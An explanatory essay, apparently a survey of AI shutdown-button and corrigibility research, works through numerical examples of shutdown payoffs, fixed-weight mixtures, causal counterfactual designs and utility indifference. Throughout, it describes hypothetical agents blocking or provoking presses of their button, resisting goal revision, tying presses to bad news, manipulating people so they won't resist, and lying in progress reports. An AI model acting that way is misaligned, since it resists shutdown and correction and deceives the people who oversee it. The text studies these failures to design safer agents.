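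Instead of calculating the maximum from outside, the programmers could try to have the agent search for it. But an agent that misses the best plan has to choose among worse ones. Suppose a plan worth 10 exists, and the payoff is 10, but the agent has found only two others:

| Plan | v_N | Probability of a press | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 0.4 | 3.6 + 4 = 7.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.8 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

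Plan B scores lower on U_N, but the agent chooses it because it makes a press more likely, perhaps by alarming the programmers. The payoffs with and without a press are equal only for an action that reaches the maximum. For any action below the maximum, the agent does better if the button is pressed.

### A fixed reward in a faulty agent

An error in the agent's goal makes the payoff harder still to choose. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a series of small decision problems. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine tries to serve a human whose preferences it has to learn from what she does.)

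The machine can do a safe task, which is worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, which is worth 2 or −50 to her with equal probability, depending on a fact about her preferences that only she knows. She can recommend one of the tasks before the machine chooses. With probability 0.9 the machine has the correct reward function. With probability 0.1 its function contains a sign error, so it treats the possible loss of 50 as a gain of 54. She can order a shutdown at one point on the way to the risky task, and the code forces the machine to obey an order given there, but the machine can also take a route around that point.

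Carey first sets the reward for shutting down at 0. The faulty machine's expected reward from the risky task is at least 2. It also assigns a small probability, below 1%, to the human giving an order by mistake. Even this small chance of a shutdown makes the detour worthwhile, because the detour doesn't reduce the machine's reward. In 5% of games the machine is faulty and the risky task is the harmful one, and the human loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in the other games, so her average is negative whatever she recommends.

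He then gives the machine a large fixed reward for shutting down, which Carey (2018) sets at 100 in a later version of the paper. The faulty machine and the sound one now both head for the button and shut down, because 100 is more than either could get by working. The human's payoff is therefore 0. When the machine could not get around the button and received no reward for shutting down, she could average 0.9 by recommending the safe task and then ordering a shutdown if the machine headed for the risky one.

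A number between 0 and 100 would not help. The faulty machine thinks the risky task is worth 2 or 54, and her advice tells it nothing about which, because by its own reckoning she should recommend the risky task in both cases. It therefore expects 28 on average, and it avoids the button at any reward below that. The sound machine, when the safe task is the right one, already prefers to shut down at any reward above 1. A reward that keeps the faulty machine from avoiding the button is thus far above what stops the sound machine from working. (The paper gives only the results for 0 and 100. The rest follows from its payoffs.)

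This matters for equation 10 because the rule takes its maximum from U_N as the programmers actually wrote it. If they calculate the payoff from what they meant to write, it will be high enough for a sound agent, but a faulty agent that overrates its own plans will find it too low and resist shutdown. They could calculate the maximum from the code instead, and an absurdly high result might reveal the error, but they would then be relying on the calculation to find the kind of mistake the button is meant to catch.

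Unlike the agent in the three-step model, Carey's machine learns about its goal from the human and has code that can override its choice at the button. Neither feature makes the fixed reward work, because the machine chooses its route before it reaches the point where the code applies.

### When the agent's prospects change

Even if the programmers start with the right number, it may not stay right. Soares and colleagues write that the expectation of U_N "may vary wildly" while the agent operates. They imagine an agent that is initially indifferent between working and shutting down, then wins the lottery. The winnings raise what it can achieve under U_N, so it now has a reason to prevent its shutdown. An agent that suffers a loss has a reason to get its button pressed, since shutting down spares it the loss.

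The example with three actions shows how large the effect can be. The payoff stays at 10, tampering in either direction still costs 1, and the press probabilities are the same as before. Only the best normal outcome changes:

| v_N of the default action | Default | Blocking | Pressing | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leaves the button alone |
| 50 | 34 | 45.1 | 13.9 | Blocks |
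| 2 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 9.1 | Presses |

After the windfall, the agent would give up as much as 13.3 of its 50 to block the button. After the loss, it would accept a further fall from 2 to almost −38 to have the button pressed, because that fall would count in only 10 of 100 runs.

Drift can also happen without anything as unusual as a lottery. In the project that yields 10 or 0, a payoff of 5 is right until the agent learns the result. If the project succeeds, v_N is 10, the default action is worth 8 and blocking is worth 8.6, so the agent blocks. If it fails, v_N is 0, the default action is worth 2 and pressing is worth 4.4, so the agent presses. An agent that becomes better at its work drifts toward blocking, and the programmers will usually want it to improve.

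The programmers could revise the payoff from time to time if the agent let them. If the agent's prospects have risen to 50 while its payoff is still 10, resetting the payoff to 50 will make it leave the button alone. Under its current utility function, leaving the button alone is worth 34, while keeping the old payoff and blocking the button is worth 45.1. Omohundro expects intelligent systems to judge changes to their goals by their present goals. An agent that does this would give up as much as 11.1 to avoid the revision. The programmers would then have to protect the revision as well as the shutdown, with the same difficulty. To avoid this, they have to build the adjustment into the agent's utility function from the beginning, as in Armstrong's proposal.

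### Careful and careless shutdowns

Equation 10 does not apply to the richer versions of U_S, in which the score also depends on the first action, because the utility available after a press then varies with that action.

Suppose somebody presses the button when the agent is halfway through putting up a building. U_S gives 10 for a careful shutdown (with all the machinery safely halted), 4 for a careless one (with a load left hanging from a crane), and 0 for carrying on. The agent can build fast, which is worth 10 under U_N but allows only a careless shutdown. Or it can fit safety stops to the machinery first, which lowers v_N to 7 but makes a careful shutdown possible.

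If the probability of a press is 0.4 and the agent can't change it, building fast is worth 6 + 1.6 = 7.6 and fitting the stops is worth 4.2 + 4 = 8.2. The agent fits the stops, as the programmers would want. But if the agent can tamper with the button, each plan gives it a reason to do so. Building fast is worth 10 without a press and 4 with one, so an agent with that plan has a reason to prevent a press. Fitting the stops is worth 7 without a press and 10 with one, which gives the agent a reason to cause a press. Suppose again that tampering reduces the payoff without a press by 1, and can lower the probability of a press to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Fitting the stops and then causing a press is worth 0.6 + 9 = 9.6, more than any other combination. If the agent can't cause a press, its best plan is to build fast and block the button, which is worth 8.1 + 0.4 = 8.5.

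Adding a constant to U_S does not fix this. The programmers would have to add 6 to balance the fast plan but subtract 3 to balance the plan with safety stops. Rescaling U_S does not help either. The only rescaling that balances both plans multiplies U_S by −0.5 and adds 12. This turns the 4 into 10 and the 10 into 7, so the agent would prefer the careless shutdown. Balancing both plans without reversing the scale of U_S requires a separate correction for each first action.

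If the programmers returned to a flat payoff, the agent would get as much for a shutdown that drops the crane's load as for a safe one. It would also have no reason to keep itself easy to stop. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) point out that an agent can escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that people don't dare press the button even though they have it and understand the situation. They therefore ask that an agent be *cautious*, meaning that people can shut it down at any time without an expected loss. Whether an agent is cautious depends on what it did before anyone pressed the button, and a payoff based only on its final action can't take that into account.

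### A payoff of zero that nobody chose

Designers may set the shutdown payoff without noticing. A reinforcement learner that has shut down collects no more rewards, so shutdown is worth 0 unless the designers assign it another value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a short proof that the optimal policy then refuses an immediate shutdown whenever continuing has a higher expected value.

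This need not be a fault. Nalisnick's lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem* describe a case in which 0 is a good choice. Suppose the utility function is positive exactly when an outcome is good for people and negative when it is bad. The agent then shuts itself down without an order if it expects to do harm, and it ignores an order only if it expects to do good. The argument fails if the function is only an approximation, because people may then need to stop an agent that expects a positive result. It also requires the function's zero to be in the right place, and an agent's preferences alone do not determine where the zero is.

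Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that much can depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. They study AIXI, a mathematical model of a general reinforcement learner that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. No computer could run it. Some of its hypotheses give probabilities for the next observation that add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, for instance, the remaining 0.1 belongs to no observation. Martin and colleagues treat this missing probability as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no further actions.

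They prove that an agent maximising its expected reward values this kind of death the same as a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. Nobody has to write the 0 into the program, because missing observations add nothing to the sum.

Two further theorems concern a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If all rewards are zero or positive, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Rewards usually range from 0 to 1, which makes death the worst possible outcome. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the range becomes −1 to 0, and death becomes the best possible outcome. For example, the subtraction turns a constant reward of 0.3, which the agent prefers to death, into −0.7, which is worse than death.

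Subtracting 1 from every reward would make no difference in an ordinary model, as with the utilities in the umbrella example, but it matters here because the reward for death stays at 0 while the others fall. If the designers add an explicit death state and subtract 1 from its reward too, the agent compares −0.7 with −1 and goes on living. The switch combination behaves the same way. When c_high is 0, the agent with values of 10, 9 and 9 blocks its button. If we subtract 20 from U_N and keep c_high at 0, the default action is worth −6, the blocking action −9.9 and the pressing action −1.1, so the agent presses the button.

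The theorems deal only with certain death, but the position of the zero also affects how much risk an agent will take. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the dangerous one gives 2 but ends the agent's existence half the time. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the safe policy is better. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes neither the gap between them nor the danger, but it makes the safe policy worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent should choose the dangerous action.

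Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's actual chance of dying, and they think it equally natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next. If they are right, we can conclude less from the theorems about how AIXI would regard its own death. The dependence on the zero still holds wherever shutdown is actually a state with a fixed reward, because the calculation there doesn't use the missing probability.

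Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use the effect as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Its designers would not have to specify a forbidden act and enforce a ban that a clever agent might get around. Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative. They admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem. One danger is that the agent might do harm to provoke someone into pressing the shutdown button.

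They also find that an agent's experience can change how much the payoff matters. AIXI does not know its environment and learns from what it observes, but it can never observe its own death. Each risky step that it survives therefore makes it more confident that the environment is safe. Under the paper's assumptions, its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual path falls towards 0, whatever the true risk. Because this estimate multiplies the payoff for death, the payoff comes to have almost no influence on what the agent does on that path. The agent may still believe that it would die if it acted differently. For example, an agent that has never stepped off a cliff has no evidence that doing so is safe.

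## Fixed weights instead of real probabilities

A well-chosen shutdown payoff removes the agent's reason to tamper with the button only while the payoff's value remains correct. Another approach is to replace the probability of a press with a constant. The phrase "mix the two goals" can describe two different designs. One adds the utility functions together and ignores the button, while the other keeps the button but weights the pressed and unpressed cases by fixed numbers.

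### Adding the two functions together

The plain weighted sum is

U = w × U_N + (1 − w) × U_S

where w is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose that running the machines scores 10 under U_N and 0 under U_S, and that halting scores 0 under U_N and 10 under U_S. Running is then worth 10w and halting 10(1 − w), whether or not anyone has pressed the button. If w is 0.6, the agent prefers running by 6 to 4 and keeps running after a press. If w is 0.4, it prefers halting, and stops before it has made a single paperclip.

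The weighted sum can also be highest for a compromise that nobody wants. If the agent could score 7 under each function by running half its machines, the sum would be 7 at any w. At w = 0.6, that is higher than the sum for either running fully or halting, so the agent would shut down half its machines and keep the rest running, whether or not anyone presses the button.

Like the agent that had only U_N, this agent leaves the button alone because pressing it would not change what the agent does. The programmers decide once, when they set w, whether the agent works or stops, and they cannot use the button to reverse that decision.

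### Constants in place of the press probability

Arbital describes a better rule under the name "naive utility mixing". Until somebody presses the button, the agent scores each first action as follows:

score(a1) = 0.75 × E[U_N, given a1 and no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S, given a1 and a press]

The agent averages U_N only over the cases in which nobody presses the button, and U_S only over those in which somebody does. (Each case must have a nonzero probability, or its average is undefined.) The button still determines which function applies, so the agent shuts down after a press. But in this *fixed-weight mixture*, the agent plans as if a press had a probability of 0.25, whatever it really believes.

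In the example with three actions, the default action had a v_N of 10 and the two kinds of tampering a v_N of 9. The mixture scores them like this:

| First action | Real probability of a press | Score if c_high is 1 | Score if c_high is 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0.4 | 7.75 | 257.5 |
| Blocking | 0.1 | 7 | 256.75 |
| Pressing | 0.9 | 7 | 256.75 |

The default action scores 0.75 higher than blocking at any payoff. Blocking cuts the real probability of a button press from 0.4 to 0.1, but the score doesn't include that probability, so the agent gains nothing by changing it and still loses a unit of normal-goal value. The programmers no longer have to guess what the agent can achieve.

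The mixture also gives a fixed weight to what happens after a press, however unlikely a press becomes. Under the switch combination, the agent had little reason to build an obedient successor once it had made a press very unlikely. In the same example, the obedient successor gives a v_N of 9.5 and a value of 8 after a press, while the disobedient one gives 10 and 0. Under the mixture, the total is 0.75 × 9.5 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.125 for the obedient successor and 7.5 for the disobedient one, whatever the real probability of a press.

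The drawback is that the agent doesn't take more care when a press becomes more likely. In the building site example, building fast scored 10 without a press and 4 with one, while fitting safety stops scored 7 and 10. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, building fast scores 8.5 overall and fitting the stops scores 7.75, so the agent would build fast even if it could see the programmers walking towards the button. It fits the stops only if the weight on U_S is more than a third, and the programmers have to choose that weight in advance.

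### Tying the press to bad news

The mixture removes the incentive to change only the probability of a press. The agent can still choose the circumstances in which a press happens, and this choice affects both averages.

Suppose the agent holds a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100 under U_N, and that U_S is constant at 0. If it leaves the button alone, its score is 0.75 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.75. If it instead commits to pressing the button whenever the ticket loses, the button stays unpressed only when the ticket wins. The average of U_N in those cases is 100, so the score rises to 0.75 × 100 = 75, even though the real chance of winning is still 1% and the real chance of a shutdown is now 99%.

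As Arbital puts it, the agent behaves as if it could give the ticket a 75% chance of winning. It would go to great lengths to carry out the plan, which beats leaving the button alone as long as it reduces the 100 by less than 99. It would also sacrifice its ordinary work. If that work is worth 10, the plan raises the score from 8.25 to 82.5, but the real expectation of U_N falls from 11 to 1.1 because the agent shuts down without doing the work in 99 runs out of 100.

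An agent that can't reach the button could arrange to alarm the programmers whenever the ticket loses, so that they press it. As with the switch combination, the harm this caused would hardly count against the plan.

Arbital's other case is the asteroid with a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. If nobody presses the button, the asteroid must have missed, so the average of U_N over outcomes without a press rises greatly. Unlike under the switch combination, the agent gains nothing by having U_S score the disaster, because the weight on U_N stays at 0.75. It acts as though its commitment had reduced the chance of a strike to 25%. Arbital compares the button to an "improbability drive", a device for making unlikely things happen.

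The agent can end up rigging the button instead of preventing a disaster. Suppose a strike is worth −100 under U_N, and U_S is again constant at 0. The agent could deflect the asteroid at a loss of 5 utility, which would reduce the chance of a strike to 10%. That is worth 0.75 × (−5 − 10) = −11.25. Rigging the button is worth 0 if it involves no loss of its own, so the agent rigs the button and doesn't deflect the asteroid. Making U_S count the strike as heavily as U_N would help here, since rigging would then be worth 0.25 × (−100) = −25 and deflecting −15. But if deflecting the asteroid meant a loss of 20, the agent would rig the button again, although deflection would still be far better by the real probabilities.

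The same trick also works against the shutdown goal. In the comments on *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, which Nate Soares posted in 2014 under the username So8res, a reader called Karl points out that an agent maximising the sum of the two averages has reason to cause a button press after news that is bad by U_N, and to prevent one after news that is bad by U_S. For example, suppose shutting down the building site scores 10 on a calm day and 0 in a storm, and half of all days are stormy. If the agent ignores the weather, the shutdown half of its score is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. If it jams the button during storms, every shutdown happens on a calm day, and this half rises to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. People then can't stop the machine during storms, when stopping it is hardest.

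### Acting on a probability the agent does not believe

Arbital calls the fixed weight an ad hoc hack, because the agent uses its actual probabilities for everything except whether the button is pressed. It warns that this could break things that depend on consistent probabilities, such as learning from evidence or carrying out earlier plans.

Fixed weights can make the agent accept a bet that is bad by its own beliefs. Suppose the agent believes that the probability of a press is 0.01, and someone offers it a gamble that loses 1 under U_N if nobody presses and gains 4 under U_S if somebody does. With weights of 0.75 on U_N and 0.25 on U_S, the gamble scores −0.75 + 1 = 0.25, so the agent accepts. Under the agent's own probabilities, the expected value is −0.99 + 0.04 = −0.95.

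The mixture's choices can't be explained by saying that the agent simply cares more about U_S, because no single scale for the two functions works at every real probability. An agent using the real probability of 0.01 would accept the same gamble if it valued U_S 33 times as highly. At a real probability of 0.5, it would have to value U_S only a third as highly as it originally did to match the mixture's choices. When the agent's own actions can change the probability, the implied scale differs from one action to the next, and the lottery plan exploits this difference.

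*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests replacing the fixed 0.25 in the formula with a probability of a press calculated from the agent's background evidence, leaving out the action it is now considering. This requires an assumption about how the agent will behave, because whether people press the button depends on what it does. One commenter warns that if the calculation assumes random actions, which would give nobody a reason to press, the agent is confident that there will be no press and puts no resources into checking the button.

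The agent could update the probability as evidence comes in, so that it watches the button more closely when a shutdown looks near. The commenter worries that the agent would then want to rewrite itself to keep today's probability permanently. It currently calculates that the button will be pressed with that probability whatever it does, so it would consider it a mistake for its later self to plan for a different one. Another commenter, writing three years after the post, adds that the lottery plan defeats this version too.

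An agent can also be designed to ignore probabilities other than that of the button being pressed. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories, or possible histories, of the same length. Thornley proves that this, together with other conditions, makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time. He argues that such an agent could be both useful and easy to shut down.

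### Looking for an action that stays best

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried to bring the weight back into line with the truth. Arbital starts with a simplified version of their idea. The agent treats the probability of a press as fixed at some number q while it compares its actions, but q has to be the probability that its chosen action really produces. It therefore looks for an action a0 that maximises

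(1 − q) × E[U_N, given a and no press] + q × E[U_S, given a and a press]

over all actions a, where q is the real probability of a press given a0. Such an action is *stable*: once the agent has settled on it and looked up the resulting probability, it has no reason to switch.

In the example with three actions, the default action is stable. It leads to a press with probability 0.4, and at a fixed weight of 0.4 it beats both kinds of tampering by 0.6.

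The asteroid can leave the agent with no stable action. Suppose that both functions count a strike as equally bad, and that the agent starts with a q of 0.1. If it commits to pressing the button if the asteroid strikes, a strike looks only 10% likely. But that commitment leads to a press 99% of the time, so q has to be 0.99, and at that weight the same commitment makes a strike look 99% likely. The agent then does better by committing to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes a strike look 1% likely. This new commitment leads to a press only 1% of the time, so q has to be 0.01. At that weight the original commitment looks best again, so the agent keeps switching between the two.

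The lottery has a stable action, and it is the wrong one. Pressing if the ticket loses gives a q of 0.99. At that weight the plan is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, and leaving the button alone is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the agent sticks to the plan. If it began by leaving the button alone, q would be close to 0, the plan would look about a hundred times better, and it would switch. The requirement that q be accurate therefore does not stop the agent from tying the press to bad news. (Arbital does not work through this case, but it follows from the formula.)

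The version Olah and Taylor proposed is causal. The agent considers what would happen if something outside the world set the button to "pressed" or "not pressed" and left everything else as it was. Setting the button to "not pressed" doesn't make an asteroid miss, so the agent has no reason to link the two. Arbital's article suggests that such an agent might still misbehave, because it can no longer account for the real correlation between the button and other events, and may give the actual world zero or near-zero probability.

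### What the causal version does in small games

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, in which Taylor formalised Olah's idea, lets the agent choose its action at random with probabilities of its own choosing. A stable mixture of actions then always exists, by a result called Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The post illustrates this with four actions:

| Action | Utility if nobody presses | Utility if somebody presses | What really happens to the button |
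| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | Nobody presses it |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | The agent presses it |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | People press it |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | Nobody can press it |

None of the four is stable by itself. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, but with the button held unpressed, the agent would have done better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, but with the button held pressed, it would have done better to shut down.

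The only stable choice is to shut down at once half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The probability of a press is then 0.5, and with that weight the agent calculates a utility of 5 for each of these actions, 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. As the programmers wanted, the agent neither destroys the button nor presses it. But its real utility is always 0. When it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button, so its utility depends on paperclips and it has made none. When it makes paperclips, people press the button, so its utility depends on shutting down, which it has not done.

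A longer game, with ten steps, produces a similar gap. On each step the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy it. People press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. Its utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of steps it spends switched off if somebody does. According to a commenter's calculation, the agent shuts down at the start with probability 4/9. With probability 5/9 it makes paperclips until people press the button, then shuts down for the last two steps. The agent values this policy at 50/9, or about 5.6, but its real expected utility is 10/9, or about 1.1.

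The comments on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* also include a simpler problem. A fair coin lands, the agent makes either a staple or a paperclip, and then the button goes down if the coin landed heads. Paperclips count only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't. An agent that sees the coin should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. The causal agent treats the button's state as set by something outside the world, so the coin gives it no information about the button. It therefore ignores the coin and always makes whichever item is worth more.

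The commenters disagree about whether this is a fault. One thinks the rule was meant to work this way, since the coin matters only through its effect on the button. Another would like an agent that, unlike the causal agent, can notice that its programmers are about to shut it down, take this as a sign that its goal is wrong, and begin a safe shutdown before it does more damage.

### A fixed probability with counterfactual observations

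In the 2014 comments where Karl raised his objection, another reader, lackofcheese, proposed a way to keep the fixed weight and defeat the lottery plan. The agent chooses its first action as though it will have to shut down with a fixed probability p, *whatever it observes*. Its utility function is:

U(a1, o, a2) = (1 − p) × U_N(a1, o, a2) + p × max over b of U_S(a1, o, b), if o shows no press

U(a1, o, a2) = p × U_S(a1, o, a2) + (1 − p) × max over b of U_N(a1, o, b), if o shows a press

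The variable b stands for any final action the agent could have taken. After a press, the agent's actual final action affects only the U_S term, so it shuts down. The other term is a credit for the work it could have done if it had treated the same observation as a signal to carry on. Without a press, the terms switch roles, so the agent works and receives a credit for how well it could have shut down.

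When the agent takes its best final action, both lines give the same total, (1 − p) times the best available U_N plus p times the best available U_S, so it doesn't matter to the agent whether an observation counts as a press. Unlike in Arbital's mixture, the observations keep their real probabilities. If p is 0.25 and the agent plans to press when its lottery ticket loses, its score is 0.01 × 75 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.75, the same as if it left the button alone. Pressing the button after a loss doesn't remove the loss from the calculation. If the plan takes any effort, leaving the button alone is better.

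The agent also has a reason to stay easy to stop, since every total includes p times the value of the best available shutdown. That reason would disappear if p were close to 0, and lackofcheese says a related formula that Karl had proposed has the same effect.

So8res rewrote the proposal in causal terms. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N plus the U_S it would have expected if something had set the button to "pressed". If somebody presses it, the agent receives U_S plus the U_N it would have expected if something had set the button to "not pressed". He dropped the fixed probability p, because doubling the odds of a shutdown has the same effect as doubling every number in U_S. The fixed probability therefore only weights U_S against U_N, and needn't match any real probability. He thought the method seemed to meet all five requirements, but he wasn't confident in it and invited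 readers to find flaws.

lackofcheese named one of them. The agent weighs obedience against its ordinary goal at a fixed rate, so a large enough prize will outweigh it. Suppose p is 0.25 and an obedient successor adds 8 to U_S, which makes obedience worth 2. If it costs 0.5 under U_N, the agent loses only 0.375 by building it in, and does so. But an agent that has decided to take over the world in order to save it might think that obedience in its army of subagents would cost 100, and the resulting loss of 75 is far more than 2. Multiplying U_S by 100 would make obedience worth 200 and settle that case. In everyday decisions, though, the agent would now give up as much as 267 under U_N to keep a successor obedient, when all its ordinary work is worth 10. lackofcheese's answer is a U_S that penalises large failures of obedience more heavily than small ones, which leaves the difficulty to whoever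 has to write U_S.

Stuart Armstrong found a different flaw. Suppose the programmers are certain to press the button, and a stranger offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 under U_N now and gets 2 back if the observation does not count as a press. The agent accepts, even though it will lose 1 and get nothing back. Its utility after a press includes the U_N it would have had without one, and in that imagined case the deal brings −1 + 2 = 1.

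So8res replied that the wording of the deal matters. He separated the observation into a marker that records "pressed" or "not pressed" and everything else, including the sight of people pushing the button. The imagined change affects only the marker. The agent therefore refuses if the stranger promises to pay when people do not push the button, because people push it in the imagined case too, but accepts if the payment depends on the *marker* reading "not pressed". So8res conceded that this makes the agent open to blackmail. He thought this could be fixed by having the agent act as if nobody could observe the marker or base a decision on it, but he expected that to be very hard to set up.

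He also raised a problem with successor agents. The formula contains the agent's expectations about what would have happened. If the agent builds a second agent that maximises the same function with the first agent's expectations written in, the second probably has an incentive to exploit any mistakes in them. Extending the method past three steps would require a separate correction for every partial history, which would leave many such mistakes to exploit.

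*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* makes the imagined change part of the world. On rare and equally likely occasions, a hidden mechanism either holds the button up whatever anyone does or pushes it down without anyone's help. The agent counts U_N only in the first case and U_S only in the second, each with a fixed weight. Pushing or guarding the button has no effect in either case, so the agent has no reason to do it. Instead, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it can see whether the button has gone down.

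The agent optimizes only for situations that almost never arise. In those situations, whether the button goes down doesn't depend on whether anyone pushes it, so the agent bets as if the two were unrelated. Suppose people will push the button with probability 0.4, and somebody offers the agent a bet that gains 10 under U_N if they push and the button stays up, and loses 1 if they don't push. Where the mechanism holds the button up, the bet's expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, so the agent takes it. In reality a pushed button nearly always goes down, so the agent almost never wins the bet.

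According to the post, Yudkowsky pointed out the more dangerous problem. If people push the button and it stays up, they will try to stop the agent some other way, perhaps with bombs. This is one of the rare situations in which U_N counts, so the agent has a reason to prepare for it, for example by psychologically manipulating people beforehand so that they won't resist. The programmers could promise never to use bombs after a failed press, but the post describes this remedy as brittle and unrealistic.

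## Matching the two goals: utility indifference

An agent with the switch combination cares whether the button is pressed whenever it expects more utility in one case than in the other. Fixed weights hide this difference but don't remove it. A payoff fixed in advance, as in equation 10, removes it only until the agent's prospects change, and on the building site no single constant could remove it for both plans.

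The remaining possibility, *utility indifference*, is to recalculate the payoff for each first action so that, whatever the agent does, it expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

### Indifference to an explosion

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with an AI whose makers do not fully know its motives. A person holds a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first hint of defection. The threat doesn't prevent the AI from misbehaving, because the AI can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, without changing its other goals. If the AI then decided to defect, it would most likely leave the explosives alone, since a plan with fewer steps has fewer ways to fail, and the person with the detonator could still stop it.

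Armstrong looked for a correction that works even if nobody understands the utility function. The obvious method, making the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of defecting, requires the makers to know the utility of defecting. If they knew it, they would set it to zero or minus infinity instead.

He takes a chance event X with two outcomes, 0 and 1, and supposes that the makers have connected X to the explosives. He then sorts the possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within a group, the worlds with outcome 0 keep their utility, u. Each world with outcome 1 gets a new utility:

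v = u − (average utility after outcome 1) + (average utility after outcome 0)

For example, if a group's average is 20 after outcome 0 and −5 after outcome 1, every world in the group with outcome 1 gains 25, and both averages are now 20. The agent's preferences among those worlds stay the same, because they all gain the same amount. Armstrong proves that the probability of outcome 1 doesn't affect the agent's decisions before X.

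He recommends a quantum measurement for X, partly because the probability of each outcome stays constant. It also avoids dividing zero by zero, which would happen if the agent worked out beforehand that outcome 0 was impossible and then had to average over worlds with a total probability of zero.

Armstrong thought that an agent able to rewrite itself would normally keep the correction, but warned that this was not guaranteed. The agent might also keep the correction but defeat its purpose, for instance by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

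### The minus sign in front of the shutdown goal

Arbital restates the proposal for the shutdown button. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus an offset, θ (theta), which is the most it can expect under U_N minus the most it can expect under U_S. The entry also reports Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's objection that when an agent makes a series of choices, its prospects change, so θ has to change too. The designers must then decide how the agent regards future changes in θ.

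Suppose the best normal outcome is worth 10 today and a shutdown is worth 8, so θ is 2. A windfall then raises the best normal outcome to 50, so θ must rise to 42 to keep the agent indifferent. If the agent judges the future by today's offset, it values a later shutdown at 10 and continued work at 50. It doesn't want its later self to be indifferent between them, so it has a reason to stop θ from changing. Arbital calls such an agent dynamically inconsistent.

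The designers can avoid this by writing the recalculation into the utility function from the start. But θ contains U_S with a minus sign. If the agent does something that would turn a shutdown into a disaster, lowering the shutdown's value from 8 to −100, θ rises by 108 and cancels the loss. The agent then behaves as if U_N were its entire utility function, and if it can modify itself, it has no reason to keep its shutdown routine. The lesson given on Arbital is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

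The 2015 version also writes the recalculation into the utility function, so it keeps the minus sign. Soares and colleagues describe it as a variation on a technique from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which adapts his 2010 idea to agents whose utility functions change. The three-step model makes it possible to calculate what the method achieves and what it gives up.

### The offset term

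Soares and colleagues define the combined function as follows:

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o shows no press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if o shows a press

The *offset term*, f, depends on the first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N, given a1 and no press] − E[U_S, given a1 and a press]

The first part is a bonus, added after a press, equal to the utility the agent would have expected without one, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a press. The second part is a penalty equal to the utility the agent expects from shutting down, so the agent gains nothing by causing a press. Averaged over the cases with a press, the penalty cancels U_S and only the bonus remains.

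To calculate f, we need to know how the agent will respond to a press. We can work this out from U_S alone, so the definition is not circular, even though the response maximises U and U contains f. By the time the agent responds, it has already taken its first action, so f(a1) adds the same number to the utility of every final action still open to it and does not change which one is best.

In the example with three actions, the offset takes these values:

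| First action | v_N | Probability of a press | Offset if shutdown is worth 1 | Offset if shutdown is worth 1,000 | Expected utility in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 10 | 0.4 | 9 | −990 | 10 |
| Blocking | 9 | 0.1 | 8 | −991 | 9 |
| Pressing | 9 | 0.9 | 8 | −991 | 9 |

If a shutdown is worth 1, the sum for blocking is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (1 + 8) = 9. The three actions score 10, 9 and 9 whatever a shutdown is worth, so the programmers no longer have to choose a scale for U_S. If tampering reduced utility by only 0.01, it would score 9.99, still below the default action's 10.

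The offset also fixes several earlier failures. After the windfall that raised the best normal outcome to 50, the default action scores 50 and tampering scores 49. The agent that had found only plans worth 6 and 5 used to choose the worse one because it made a press more likely, and now chooses the better one. The destructive act that lowered v_N to −50 to provoke a press used to score 11.38 when the shutdown payoff was 12. It now scores −50, because the offset makes the harm count even when somebody presses.

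The offset doesn't prevent one form of manipulation. It doesn't change v_N, and the false progress report has a higher v_N than the true one, so the agent still lies.

### What the theorems establish

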